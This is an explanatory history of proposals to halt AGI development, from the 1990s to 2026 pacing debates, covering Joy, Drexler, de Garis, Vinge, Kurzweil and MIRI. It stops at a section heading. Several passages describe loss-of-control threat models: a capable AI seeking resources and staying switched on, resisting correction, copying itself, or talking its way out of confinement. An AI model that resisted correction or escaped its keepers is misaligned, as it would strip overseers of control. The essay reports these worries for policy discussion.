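# Why proposals to halt artificial general intelligence have kept returning since the 1990s

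## What counts as a proposal to halt AGI?

A proposal to halt artificial general intelligence (AGI) calls on people to stop developing machines that can do most intellectual work at least as well as humans. Some proposals would stop development for a few months, others until scientists agree it is safe to continue, and a few permanently. AI researchers began discussing the idea around 1990, and it has returned repeatedly since, most recently in bills before the US Congress. Critics have usually replied that somebody else will build AGI anyway.

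### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, whereas a chess program does so in only one. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all of them. These definitions are enough to follow the argument, but they are not precise enough for an inspector to apply, and people who use the terms set the bar in very different places. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets it at a well-educated adult and scores AI systems as a percentage, with ten points for each of ten abilities, such as reasoning and visual processing. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with a zero for storing new long-term memories. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre sets the bar for "full" AGI at the level of top experts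 in essentially all cognitive tasks at once, which no single human reaches. OpenAI's 2018 charter, as quoted in Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026), defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable jobs. Aguirre also mentions leaked documents in which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion in revenue.

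In September 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of the company's new model GPT-6 Astra that he personally thought "we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. If Brockman is right, it is too late to prevent AGI, and a halt could only prevent superintelligence.

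The word "superintelligence" is no better defined. Elon Musk announced its arrival in November 2026, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions. Infobae reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", and for the time being kept the old legal definition of AI for the new word. A law that banned superintelligence under that definition would ban any program that makes recommendations, so a serious proposal has to define what it would halt.

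### The worry about control

Nearly all the proposals are motivated by the fear of losing control. Engineers do not write a modern AI system's behaviour line by line. As Aguirre explains, they adjust a very large set of numbers until the system scores well in training, and afterwards they cannot reliably tell from the numbers what it will do. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) explains why a wrong goal would be much worse in a capable system than in a weak one. Extra resources and staying switched on help with almost any goal, so a system that plans well has a reason to seek both. Indifference to human survival would be enough to make it dangerous. The makers of a weak system can notice the fault and retrain it, but a system more capable than its makers may resist correction and may already have spread copies of itself. Regulators of cars and medicines learn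 from accidents, but the first accident with such a system could be irreversible, so the proposals aim to restrict building these systems as well as using them. Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*, treats loss of control as a risk from future systems and finds that current ones are not capable enough to cause it.

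### Five questions

Two people who both want to "stop AI" may agree on very little. Five questions bring out the differences:

- What stops?
- For how long?
- What ends the halt?
- Who must comply?
- What makes them comply?

Almost nobody now wants to stop all AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, have drafted an international agreement that would restrict large-scale training and dangerous research but let people keep the safe applications they already have. Aguirre objects to systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, but would welcome powerful tools that lack at least one of the three. Inspectors cannot observe autonomy or generality in a model that does not exist yet, so both plans use compute thresholds, which apply rules to training that exceeds a set number of arithmetic operations.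 Aguirre estimates that training the leading models of early 2025 took about 10^25 to 10^26 operations. Better data and algorithms reduce the computation a developer needs, as he acknowledges, so a fixed threshold allows more capable systems over time.

A halt can also be too broad to serve its purpose. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith observes this problem in the most extreme version, an indefinite shutdown of nearly all AI development. The halt is meant to give time for alignment research (work on getting AI systems to do what people want), some of which requires AI systems to work on.

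A halt can last for a fixed period or until a condition is met. A fixed period is simpler, but it raises the question of how the time would be used. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this was his concern about the pause proposals of 2023. He thinks the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of stronger ones, but that an extra year or two now would greatly reduce the risk. Carlsmith points out more generally that safety research takes time, even if AI systems end up doing most of the work.

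Instead of a time limit, a proposal can set a release condition that must be met before development may resume. Scher and colleagues would keep the restrictions until work on superintelligence can proceed without catastrophic risk. Aguirre wants scientific understanding and governments good enough to handle the technology, and then a deliberate decision by humanity as a whole. Both conditions are demanding, and neither comes with a test the parties could use to determine whether they had met it.

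As for who must comply, a single company can hold back by itself. Carlsmith describes two ways. A company that is ahead can "burn a lead", spending its advantage on safety work until its rivals catch up, or it can drop out of the race and fall behind. Interest in collective restraint arises because burning a lead gives a company only as much time as its lead, and dropping out doesn't stop the others. However, Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent AI companies from agreeing to pause. Even companies that want to stop together may therefore need a government's help.

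One government might be enough to start. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could require American companies to slow down today with little setup. It argues that this would also slow China, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and worse algorithms to steal. Others doubt that a halt can work unless it binds every capable state. They raise the race objection, which holds that whoever stops only ensures that a rival builds AGI first.

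Proposals differ most over enforcement, and some hardly mention it. Aguirre's plan relies on only a handful of companies making the specialised chips. He would have governments cap computation by law and through security features in the chips, and make developers of the most dangerous systems strictly liable for harm, meaning liable even without proof of negligence. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each company with the same access as employees, as supervisors do in some banks. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to lead a coalition whose members do not trust one another, so much of their plan concerns verification.

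### Relinquishment, pause, ban and their neighbours

Relinquishment was the usual word around 2000 for giving up a whole line of research because it is too dangerous. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, popularized the term in a 2000 essay. Relinquishment has no planned end and depends heavily on scientists' consciences. A pause or moratorium ends on a set date or when a stated condition is met. The best-known example is the pause of at least six months proposed in an open letter in March 2023. A ban, like relinquishment, has no planned end, but it is a legal prohibition and so requires a state that can punish violations.

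The categories overlap in practice. In October 2025, the signatories of a statement called for a "prohibition" on developing superintelligence, but they would lift it given broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Their proposal is therefore a moratorium, although "prohibition" sounds like a ban. A moratorium is effectively a ban if its conditions can never be met.

Differential technological development aims to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones so that the defences arrive first. It does not require anyone to stop outright. Pacing, the word that AI company leaders took up in 2026, means slowing frontier development without stopping it. Amodei says explicitly that he does not mean a halt to training or technical progress. Under his proposal, companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

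Some supporters of pacing ask for less than that. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing down later. They did not ask any company to slow down yet, as Fortune (2026) noted. Carlsmith calls this building the brakes, which a person can support without having decided when to use them.

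Pacing can still turn into a halt. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* of November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company that reached a limit would have to stop there until it could show adequate safeguards. How often that would happen depends on how strictly somebody judges the safeguards, and the word "pacing" doesn't specify this.

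Katja Grace, a researcher at the group AI Impacts, had drawn similar distinctions in December 2022. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, counted three things as slowing down dangerous AI:

- slower AI progress in general, for instance because funding declines
- a shift of people and money from work that leads more directly to danger into other work
- a halt to some categories of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe, which could mean for ever if a kind of system turned out to be intrinsically unsafe

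She spelled these out partly because she suspected that the phrase "slowing down AI" made people think of terrorism or an implausibly utopian world agreement. Her own list is much more mundane and includes persuading funders, changing how journals publish results and restricting the supply of computing power.

In the strict sense, a proposal is a halt only if it would stop a category of work. Slowing funding or moving talent elsewhere leaves every remaining project free to reach AGI eventually. These milder measures still belong to the same history, because their supporters start from the same worry and meet the same objection about rivals.

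### Before and after 1990

Calls to stop machines are older than the computer. In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, received a letter from the English writer Samuel Butler, signed "Cellarius" and now known as *Darwin among the Machines*. Butler treated machines as a kingdom of life that was evolving much faster than animals had. He predicted that humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and that the machines would treat them kindly because they needed human labour. He called for an immediate "war to the death" in which every machine would be destroyed. He expected the objection that this was impossible, and replied that, if so, it only proved that human servitude had already begun.

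Butler may have been joking. After he had worked the idea into his novel *Erewhon*, he told Charles Darwin in a letter of 11 May 1872 that the theory was "obviously absurd" and that he had first developed it for fun. It was also a poor proposal by the five questions, because it covered everything, including the lever and the pulley, and named nobody to carry it out. Still, the objection that stopping is impossible is as old as the proposal.

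Serious proposals to halt AGI began around 1990, when people who worked on AI started to discuss a ban. People in computing had given warnings earlier, and Aguirre counts Alan Turing among them, but a person can warn about a machine without suggesting that nobody build it. In the early 1990s, the AI researcher Hugo de Garis and the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge both discussed prohibition, before the term AGI was coined. Sotala and Yampolskiy credit the term to Mark Gubrud, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) dates his paper to 1997. Amodei writes that the idea of pausing AI goes "as far back as 2023", but it is about thirty years older.

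The table sets four later proposals against the five questions. Amodei's is the odd one out, since under his plan nothing has to stop.

| Proposal | What stops? | For how long? | What ends it? | Who must comply? | What makes them comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy's essay, 2000 | Research on the most dangerous technologies, including intelligent robots | For good | Nothing planned | Scientists and engineers everywhere | Inspections and a code of conduct |
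| Open letter, 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The end of the period | All AI laboratories | Their own agreement, or else governments |
| Aguirre, 2025 | Systems with high autonomy, generality and intelligence combined | No fixed term | Enough scientific understanding and capacity to govern | Developers, first nationally and then worldwide | Compute caps, chip controls and liability |
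| Amodei, 2026 | Nothing; capabilities grow more slowly | No fixed term | Outside confirmation that models are safe enough | Anthropic, then companies in democracies, then other states | Evaluators inside companies, later governments |

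## Who proposed stopping in the 1990s and early 2000s, and what were they told?

### De Garis and Vinge

Hugo de Garis, who went on to lead projects to build artificial brains, was already worried in the late 1980s about what would happen if somebody succeeded. He called a machine far more intelligent than any person an "artilect", short for artificial intellect. In *What If AI Succeeds?* (1989), he predicted that twenty-first-century politics would revolve around whether humans or artilects should be the dominant species, and he asked for a world conference on the subject. He considered a ban in another essay, written in May 1989 and published in 1990.

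The machine de Garis feared would improve itself by making random changes to its own structure and keeping the ones that worked, as evolution does but much faster. Engineers could give it a moral code that favoured humans, but the code might not survive the changes, and people would not be intelligent enough to predict what a change would do. De Garis accepted that some intelligent machines would be obedient, but he was worried about the others. He compared his colleagues to the nuclear physicists of the 1930s, few of whom thought hard about the consequences when they learned that uranium atoms split.

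He expected artilects in 20 to 50 years. Stopping them everywhere would take a world state with the power to enforce a ban, and he doubted that one would exist by then. In the same paragraph where he raised the ban, he warned that armed forces would argue that they could not risk stopping, in case the other side built smarter robot soldiers, and that the research might keep its funding until it was too late.

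De Garis thought that if only a world government could stop artilects, that was a strong reason to set up at least a skeleton of one within a generation. He also asked whether a ban that worked should last forever. Some people, whom he called Cosmists, would say that humanity had a duty to begin the next stage of evolution. Their opponents, the Terras (later "Terrans"), would resist whatever the consequences, and he expected the conflict to become a war. One way to avoid it was to let the Cosmists build their artilects on a distant planet, but the artilects might come back.

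In a paper for a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor, Vinge (1993) predicted a "Singularity", the point at which intelligence greater than human begins to drive progress and the old rules stop applying. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and he counted human extinction among the possible results. He allowed that it might be technically impossible, for instance if single neurons compute far more than most researchers assumed. But if it was possible, he argued, it would happen even if every government in the world was in deadly fear of it. Novelists had imagined laws against thinking machines, but Vinge replied that automation brings such large economic, military and even artistic advantages that forbidding it "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

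He used the same reasoning against safety measures, arguing that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it less capable, so competition would favour the more dangerous versions. He thought locking the machine up would fail too, because a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would eventually talk its way out. He believed people could influence only the starting conditions, and he suggested more work on combining people with computers, which he thought was an easier route to superhuman intelligence than AI alone.

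Neither man offered much evidence for the objection. De Garis was predicting what generals would say, and a strong enough authority could overrule them. Vinge's version allows no such exception, but it leaves unclear who the "someone else" would be if all the governments were afraid and acted on that fear. It could be a secret project or a company, but he didn't argue for either.

### Where people discussed it

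During the 1990s most of this discussion took place in small circles of technologists, nearly all of them enthusiasts. One was the Extropians mailing list, for people who hoped technology would overcome human limits such as ageing. In *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, Finney (1997) told the list about an interview de Garis had given to *Wired*. Finney described a race to create artilects that would run alongside a "nano race", and a war in which the Terrans would pursue the Cosmists into space. He wasn't alarmed, remarking that de Garis, who was then working on a brain of a million artificial neurons, still had "a ways to go".

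The "nano race" was a race to develop molecular nanotechnology, meaning tiny machines that could build things molecule by molecule and, in some designs, copy themselves. The idea came largely from Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986). Drexler co-founded the Foresight Institute the same year to promote the benefits of such technologies and prepare for their dangers, according to the institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*. Its members treated AI and nanotechnology as linked. AI systems could design molecular machines too complicated for human engineers, and a state with either technology might gain an overwhelming military lead within days. Drexler also feared that self-copying machines could escape and reduce all life to dust, which people in the field called the "gray goo" problem. Which technology would come first was a regular topic from Foresight's first conference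 onwards, according to its *nanotech and ai*.

Drexler had set out the race objection in more detail than either de Garis or Vinge, and before both of them. He asked how anyone could stop research on AI and nanotechnology, and considered four ways:

- Researchers could refuse to do the work. Others would carry on without them.
- Voters could get their own country or alliance to ban it. This works only where the people hold power, so the more it succeeded, the more likely it was that a repressive state would take the lead.
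- Countries could agree on a worldwide ban with inspections, which he thought more promising. However, ordinary computing leads to AI in small steps, each of them useful, so there is no obvious place to draw the line. Software is also much harder for an inspector to find than a reactor.
- One country could stop the others by force. It would have to conquer rivals with nuclear weapons, watch the whole world for ever, and resist building the technology itself.

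He concluded that all four would fail and that campaigns for them would waste activists' time and alienate worried researchers. He still wanted activists to press for "selective, intelligently targeted delay" while engineers built "active shields", automated defences that would work like an immune system. He also thought the democracies should keep a large enough lead to be cautious. This approach is close to what others later called differential technological development.

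Drexler's point about drawing a line still holds, because there is little agreement on what AGI means. His point about inspection is weaker now. He imagined a hacker in a basement on the verge of a breakthrough, but the leading AI models of the 2020s needed far more computing power than a basement could hold.

Some people at Foresight concluded that the democracies had to win the race, but Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, saw the race as a reason to negotiate. His paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, written for a 1997 Foresight conference, gave AGI its name. He worried that if several roughly equal powers could suddenly multiply their arsenals, each would feel pressure to build up first, and at close quarters the side that shot first would have an advantage. He thought no country was likely to gain a decisive lead, so trying to stay ahead would produce the arms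 race it was supposed to prevent. He proposed arms control, verification and eventually a joint international security system, although he admitted that this required unprecedented cooperation. He also noted that nobody was racing yet, because nobody was close, and expected a race to start once success looked about five years away.

### Bill Joy's essay

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) brought the idea to a much wider public when *Wired* published it that April. Joy was chief scientist at Sun and had helped design microprocessors and widely used software, so readers could not easily dismiss him as an enemy of technology.

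Joy traced his worry to a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. He was sitting with the philosopher John Searle after a conference when the inventor Ray Kurzweil came over, and Searle and Kurzweil resumed an argument from their panel. Kurzweil said that technological progress would speed up and that people would become robots or merge with them. Searle said this couldn't happen because robots could not be conscious. Joy had always thought of sentient robots as science fiction, and it shook him to hear someone he respected call them a near-term possibility.

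Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. One passage troubled Joy more than the rest. It described two possible futures. In one, people let machines make more and more of their decisions, because the machines decided better, until switching them off would amount to suicide. In the other, a small elite kept control of the machines and no longer needed anyone else. Joy turned the page and found that the author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the reasoning and felt he had to answer it.

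Joy found little comfort in the views of other technologists. The roboticist Hans Moravec had written that superior robots would displace humans much as North American mammals displaced the marsupials of South America. Joy flew to Los Angeles to see Danny Hillis, a computer designer whose judgment he trusted more than anyone's. Hillis told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them.

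Joy's own argument began with computing power. He had expected progress in chips to reach physical limits around 2010, but advances in molecular electronics persuaded him that it could continue for another 30 years. He expected machines by 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he thought enough for an intelligent robot. He had spent decades trying to make software reliable, without much success, and did not trust engineers to design a replacement for the human species.

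He thought self-replication set the new technologies apart, because a robot, an engineered organism or a nanomachine can make more of itself, while a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and large facilities. With genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, knowledge alone would eventually be enough, so a small group or one person could cause a catastrophe. Companies were also developing these technologies for profit, whereas governments had developed the older weapons in military laboratories.

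This argument fits an engineered virus better than AI. A machine that can outwit the people trying to stop it is dangerous even if only one exists, and nobody in 2000 knew how to build one. Joy did discuss machines displacing humans, but most of the essay's urgency comes from things that spread.

Joy considered two alternatives before proposing a halt. Humanity could spread into space, but most people would stay behind, and the dangers might follow those who left. Engineers could also build defences such as Drexler's active shields. Joy thought these would not be ready in time and could be as dangerous as the threat, because a shield that patrolled the whole biosphere might attack it by mistake. He concluded that the only realistic option was relinquishment, by which he meant "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge", though he never listed which kinds.

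Joy knew about the race objection, and wrote that an arms race over these technologies was perhaps the greatest risk because such races are so hard to end. But the United States was not at war in 2000 and had no enemy like Hitler to beat. Habit, commerce and curiosity drove the work, and he hoped people could still bring them under control if they acted before a race began.

Joy cited the atomic scientists as a warning. They had started work on the bomb because they feared that Germany would get it first, but the project continued after Germany surrendered, mostly from momentum, Joy thought. After the war, Robert Oppenheimer helped write a plan under which countries would hand nuclear weapons work to an international agency. A version of it, the Baruch Plan, went to the United Nations in June 1946 and failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Scientists from both sides didn't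 begin meeting regularly until the Pugwash conferences started in 1957, which Joy thought was about 15 years too late.

Joy cited biological weapons as a case that had gone well. The United States had given up developing them without waiting for other countries to do the same. By his account, the reasoning was that such weapons take enormous effort to invent but are easy to copy, so inventing them would mostly arm rogue states and terrorists. An international convention against biological weapons followed in 1972, and one against chemical weapons in 1993. The example directly answers the race objection, because it describes a case in which going first makes a country less safe. It applies to AI only if rivals can copy an advance much more easily than they could develop it themselves.

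Joy thought verification would be difficult but possible. He admitted that it would be harder than for nuclear weapons, because the new technologies had so many commercial uses that forbidden work would be hard to tell from permitted work. He wanted inspections of laboratories and online activity on an unprecedented scale, with new protections for companies' trade secrets, and he expected people to resist the loss of privacy. Scientists and engineers would also have to adopt an ethical code like the Hippocratic oath and report violations, even if doing so ended their careers. He modelled the inspections on those for biological weapons, a weak precedent because the 1972 convention has no inspection system of its own.

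Joy was less definite in public afterwards. In Walker's *An Interview with Bill Joy* (2000), he called a political movement to constrain the whole sector "very rational", but said that the institutions to make such a choice did not yet exist. A news item on the Foresight Institute's website reported that he told a conference that autumn that people had misread him as wanting to ban some kinds of research, when he only wanted a return to common sense. That seems inconsistent with his essay, which included inspectors who would have had no clear purpose without a ban.

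### What Joy was told

The philosopher Max More, president of Extropy Institute, answered within weeks in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He accused Joy of ignoring years of work on these dangers at Foresight and elsewhere. That was a little unfair, since Joy had spoken at Foresight's first conference in 1989 and appears among the participants in Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Foresight/IMM Senior Associates Gathering*. (More also got the story of the hotel bar wrong, and put Moravec in Searle's place.)

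More's main practical argument was that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies with such large medical, economic and military benefits. The world had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though they are terrifying and comparatively easy to detect. He thought a partly successful attempt would be worse than none, because it would disarm the responsible and leave the technology to "those full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He concluded that open societies should speed up and work on defences as they went.

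Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnologist who advised the Foresight Institute, said in an interview excerpted in its *Merkle to ACM* that relinquishment doesn't work at all unless it is completely effective. If 99.99 percent of developers comply, he said, the remaining 0.01 percent will build the technology.

This argument leaves out time. A few holdouts with little money should need much longer than a worldwide industry, and a delay helps if others use it to prepare. Gubrud had estimated that a serious effort to build molecular machines would cost billions of dollars, and thought it foolish to expect a small team to manage it soon. More and Merkle also assumed that the danger came from bad people. Joy told Walker that he was less worried about a James Bond villain than about a normal business venture with a disastrous outcome nobody foresaw. If responsible developers can cause the catastrophe by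 accident, making sure they get there first does not help much. More's comparison of stopping unilaterally to disarming unilaterally was stronger, because a rival state has the money and people that a fringe group lacks.

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, was more sympathetic. He shared many of Joy's fears, had helped to cause them, and often found himself defending Joy against people who thought the technologies impossible. But as Kurzweil read him, Joy wanted to abandon whole fields, such as nanotechnology, and Kurzweil thought this could not work either, even though it was less than the abandonment of all modern technology that Kaczynski wanted. A general trend towards smaller components was leading to nanotechnology, and many unrelated groups were pursuing it for different reasons, so nobody could cancel it as a single project. Kurzweil argued that a ban would drive the work underground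 and leave the expertise to terrorists and other irresponsible people. He also called giving up technological progress "economic suicide" for a company or a country.

Kurzweil instead proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment, which means giving up specific dangerous designs but continuing other work in the field. Foresight had drafted a guideline under which nanotechnologists would not develop machines able to copy themselves in a natural environment. Another rule would forbid self-copying machines that carry their own instructions. In Merkle's "broadcast architecture", each machine would have to fetch its instructions from a secure central server, so the operators could stop it from multiplying. Kurzweil also wanted regulators, technical defences and police surveillance.

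Fine-grained relinquishment would require people to give up much less than Joy's version, and they may not want what they would be giving up anyway. Max More accepted a voluntary form of it, although he warned that careless or hostile developers would refuse even that. It is weak as an answer about AI because Kurzweil's examples were all about nanotechnology, and he named no kind of AI system that researchers should agree not to build. In 2025, Aguirre tried to fill that gap with a proposal based on three combined traits.

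Kurzweil offered computer viruses as grounds for optimism. They copy themselves, and people once feared that they would destroy computer networks, but the damage they do is a tiny fraction of the benefit of computers. He expected the objection that viruses don't kill anyone, and answered that people would defend themselves far more vigorously against something that did. But the people who write viruses are no more intelligent than the people who write the defences, whereas a machine could be more intelligent than its opponents.

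More and Kurzweil also argued that stopping would be wrong even if it were possible. Kurzweil asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that research on bioengineered treatments was over because somebody might misuse it. More described ageing and death as a "serial extinction" that already kills everybody, and held people who delayed a cure partly responsible. This is a serious objection to Joy, because he had put genetics on his list. It is weaker against a proposal that stops only AGI and lets medical research continue, although a supporter of AGI can reply that it would find cures faster. More also said that better odds of survival would not change his mind, because he valued the search for knowledge and the overcoming of human limits above survival, and evidence about whether stopping was feasible could not resolve that disagreement.

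Others doubted that the danger was real. Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, pointed out that people can't even agree whether cars have been good for society, let alone judge technologies that don't exist. In a reply excerpted in Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he argued that faster chips would not necessarily be smarter and that researchers should carry on until the fears were based on more than imagination. He was right that speed alone does not produce intelligence, and Joy had relied heavily on forecasts of computing power. But waiting for evidence is sensible unless the first accident could be irreversible, as Joy feared.

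By treating three technologies as one threat, Joy also made his case easier to attack. In news items that the Foresight Institute collected in 2000, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks compared worrying about runaway nanomachines to worrying about accidents with time machines. The chemist George Whitesides said that nobody could build a self-replicating robot at any size. Neither remark bears on whether a computer could become more intelligent than people, but readers who came to see runaway nanomachines as a fantasy had a reason to dismiss the rest of the essay too.

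In *The Invisible Future*, John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid agreed that Joy was no Luddite, and noted that Einstein and Oppenheimer had also warned about a technology they understood. But they thought he looked only at the technology and overlooked how society shapes and restrains it. Their criticism can also be used to defend relinquishment, since a campaign for it is one way society might restrain a technology.

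In 2008, the AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord examined Joy's essay and concluded that its reasoning about robots failed. He wrote that the future might be dark but Joy had not shown it, and that people should fear what some humans might do with robots more than the robots themselves. He objected in particular that Joy, like Moravec and Hillis, took a person to be a kind of software that could move from one body to another. That assumption matters much less to the danger than to the hope of living on inside machines, because a machine could outperform people without having a mind like theirs.

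Bringsjord added a separate argument, though he said his case against Joy did not depend on it. Researchers had been trying to build a machine with human cognitive powers since 1950. He argued that if the mind were really a computer, they should have succeeded after more than 50 years, but no machine could yet hold a conversation as well as a sharp toddler. Chatbots could do that easily by the early 2020s.

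### McKibben's *Enough*, and what happened next

The environmental writer Bill McKibben made the next prominent call to stop in *Enough*, a book published in April 2003. According to his own page about the book, he warned that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology each threatened to take humanity past a point of no return. While Joy feared that these technologies would go wrong, McKibben was at least as worried that they would work, and that people who could redesign themselves or their children would lose what gave their lives meaning. He called them "the most anti-choice technologies anyone's ever thought of" because parents who felt compelled to use them would be choosing for every later generation. Reason's *Enough Already* quotes that line in order to attack it.

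According to Leonardo Digital Reviews, he accepted gene therapy that treats only the patient, but objected to genetic changes that children would inherit and to the potential of robots and nanomachines to destroy the world. Most of the book is about genes, and The Nation's *Germline Warfare* calls inheritable genetic engineering its main thread, with robots and nanotechnology as further examples of the same threat to human nature. AI was therefore a secondary topic in the best-known book of the period that argued for stopping it.

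McKibben rejected the premise of the race objection. He argued that nobody can predict the future, so people who call a technology inevitable are using a trick to end the discussion before it starts. He supported this with historical cases in which societies had rejected a technology. He was right that "inevitable" is a prediction and needs evidence. However, Drexler had given specific reasons why a ban would be hard to negotiate and enforce, and a person can accept those reasons without believing that any technology is inevitable.

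In his endorsement of the book, Joy called it a must-read and repeated that these technologies threatened civilisation and even the human species. But neither man had built an organisation to pursue the idea or drafted a law or treaty. Joy had raised the subject twice at the Aspen Institute and had asked the American Academy of Arts and Sciences to take it up through its work with Pugwash. No government adopted relinquishment as a policy for AI. Meanwhile, investors were moving into nanotechnology. Within months of Joy's essay, the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson reported at a Foresight retreat that he had received his first two business plans for nanotechnology companies, according to a Foresight Institute news item.

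Fine-grained relinquishment was more successful. Prominent technologists endorsed it, and Foresight had a written guideline. Supporters also gave up little at the time, because by Kurzweil's own estimate, the self-copying nanomachines they promised not to release were at least a decade away, and probably more than two.

De Garis, meanwhile, kept building artificial brains, and in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001) he described his team's plan in Brussels for one with nearly 100 million neurons. He now predicted that a war over artilects would kill billions of people, and he saw no way to avoid it. He said he was raising the alarm so that humanity could still choose to stop the artilects before they existed. Yet he did not think that work on artificial brains should stop, since for the next 30 years or so they would be too useful for anyone to suppress. He called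 himself both a Cosmist and a Terran, and admitted that he would find a universe without artilects a greater tragedy than the end of the human species. He was confident that the artilect debate would be on everyone's mind within a few years, but that took more than two decades.

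## Why did AI safety researchers set the idea aside until 2022?

Joy and McKibben never built an organisation to stop intelligent machines. In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others who feared such machines founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to make them safe. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which now wants a halt but in its early years thought one was impossible. Much of the small AI safety field that grew up in those years seems to have agreed.

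### Building a safe AI first

Yudkowsky gave the institute's reasons in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). Joy had written that "we" must give up dangerous technologies, and Yudkowsky replied that humanity isn't united enough to make such a decision. If it were, it could end world hunger much more easily. As a test, he suggested that anyone who claimed to be able to turn the whole planet away from computing should first get it to give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses.

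He thought a ban might at most cover the United States and most other countries. As computers got cheaper, AI would come within reach of a country that ignored the ban, then a faction, and then a lone hacker. A few violations wouldn't matter much for cloning, since its opponents only need to keep it rare, but opponents of AI would have to prevent anyone from ever succeeding.

He also expected a failed ban to do harm by driving AI projects out of public view, stopping researchers from sharing ideas about safety, and giving the lead to people less likely to care about it. In the mailing-list thread *Keeping AI at bay*, also from 2001, he argued that slowing down would increase the risk, and he accused Joy of treating a 60% existential risk (a risk of extinction or something equally final) and a 20% one as identical disasters. His argument works only if the extra years help rogue builders more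 than they help safety research, and nobody could measure whether they would.

Yudkowsky's alternative was "Friendly AI", a system whose goal is to benefit people and which keeps that goal after rewriting itself. He thought the best time to create one was shortly after computers became powerful enough. His general advice for influencing technology was to speed up the kind you want. A small group could start doing that immediately, and every new supporter would help, whereas a campaign for a ban would achieve nothing until it had enough political power.

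He also rejected regulation. Almost every rule he had heard proposed was an unbreakable command for the machine, like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, but he thought that once an AI stopped wanting to be friendly, its makers had already lost. He also thought no court could check what mattered, such as whether the programmers had been honest with themselves. He preferred to rely on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to handle the safety problem.

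A talent for making systems capable does not give anyone the time or the motive to make them safe, especially in a race. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote that the institute had made a fundamental error by failing to see how important politics would be in creating safe AI. He wanted international regulation to ensure that powerful AI systems would value people's long-term well-being, but he didn't ask for a halt either.

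The institute also had to decide what a Friendly AI should want, and Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) revised that part of the theory. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues put the general idea more simply in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), suggesting that perhaps the AI could do what people would tell it to do if they knew everything it knew and thought as fast. They expected the AI to keep good goals once it had them, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. But their only examples of existing AI systems with stable goals were theoretical toys.

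The 2010 paper addressed Joy's proposal in a few lines. It argued that AI promised such large benefits and competitive advantages that a restrictive treaty would be difficult to enforce, so the institute's main approach was Friendly AI. "Difficult to enforce" is a much weaker claim than Yudkowsky's in 2001, but it led to the same plan. The paper also suggested that AI probably depended more on a new insight about software than on faster hardware, in which case inspectors would have had very little to look for.

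In 2008 Yudkowsky sorted strategies by how many people had to cooperate. He thought that a strategy requiring everybody was unworkable, and that one requiring a majority could succeed only if its supporters had decades to build a movement. He preferred strategies that a small, capable group could carry out alone, such as building a Friendly AI. There turned out to be at least 15 years to build a movement, although nobody could have known that in 2008.

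### Changing the order of inventions

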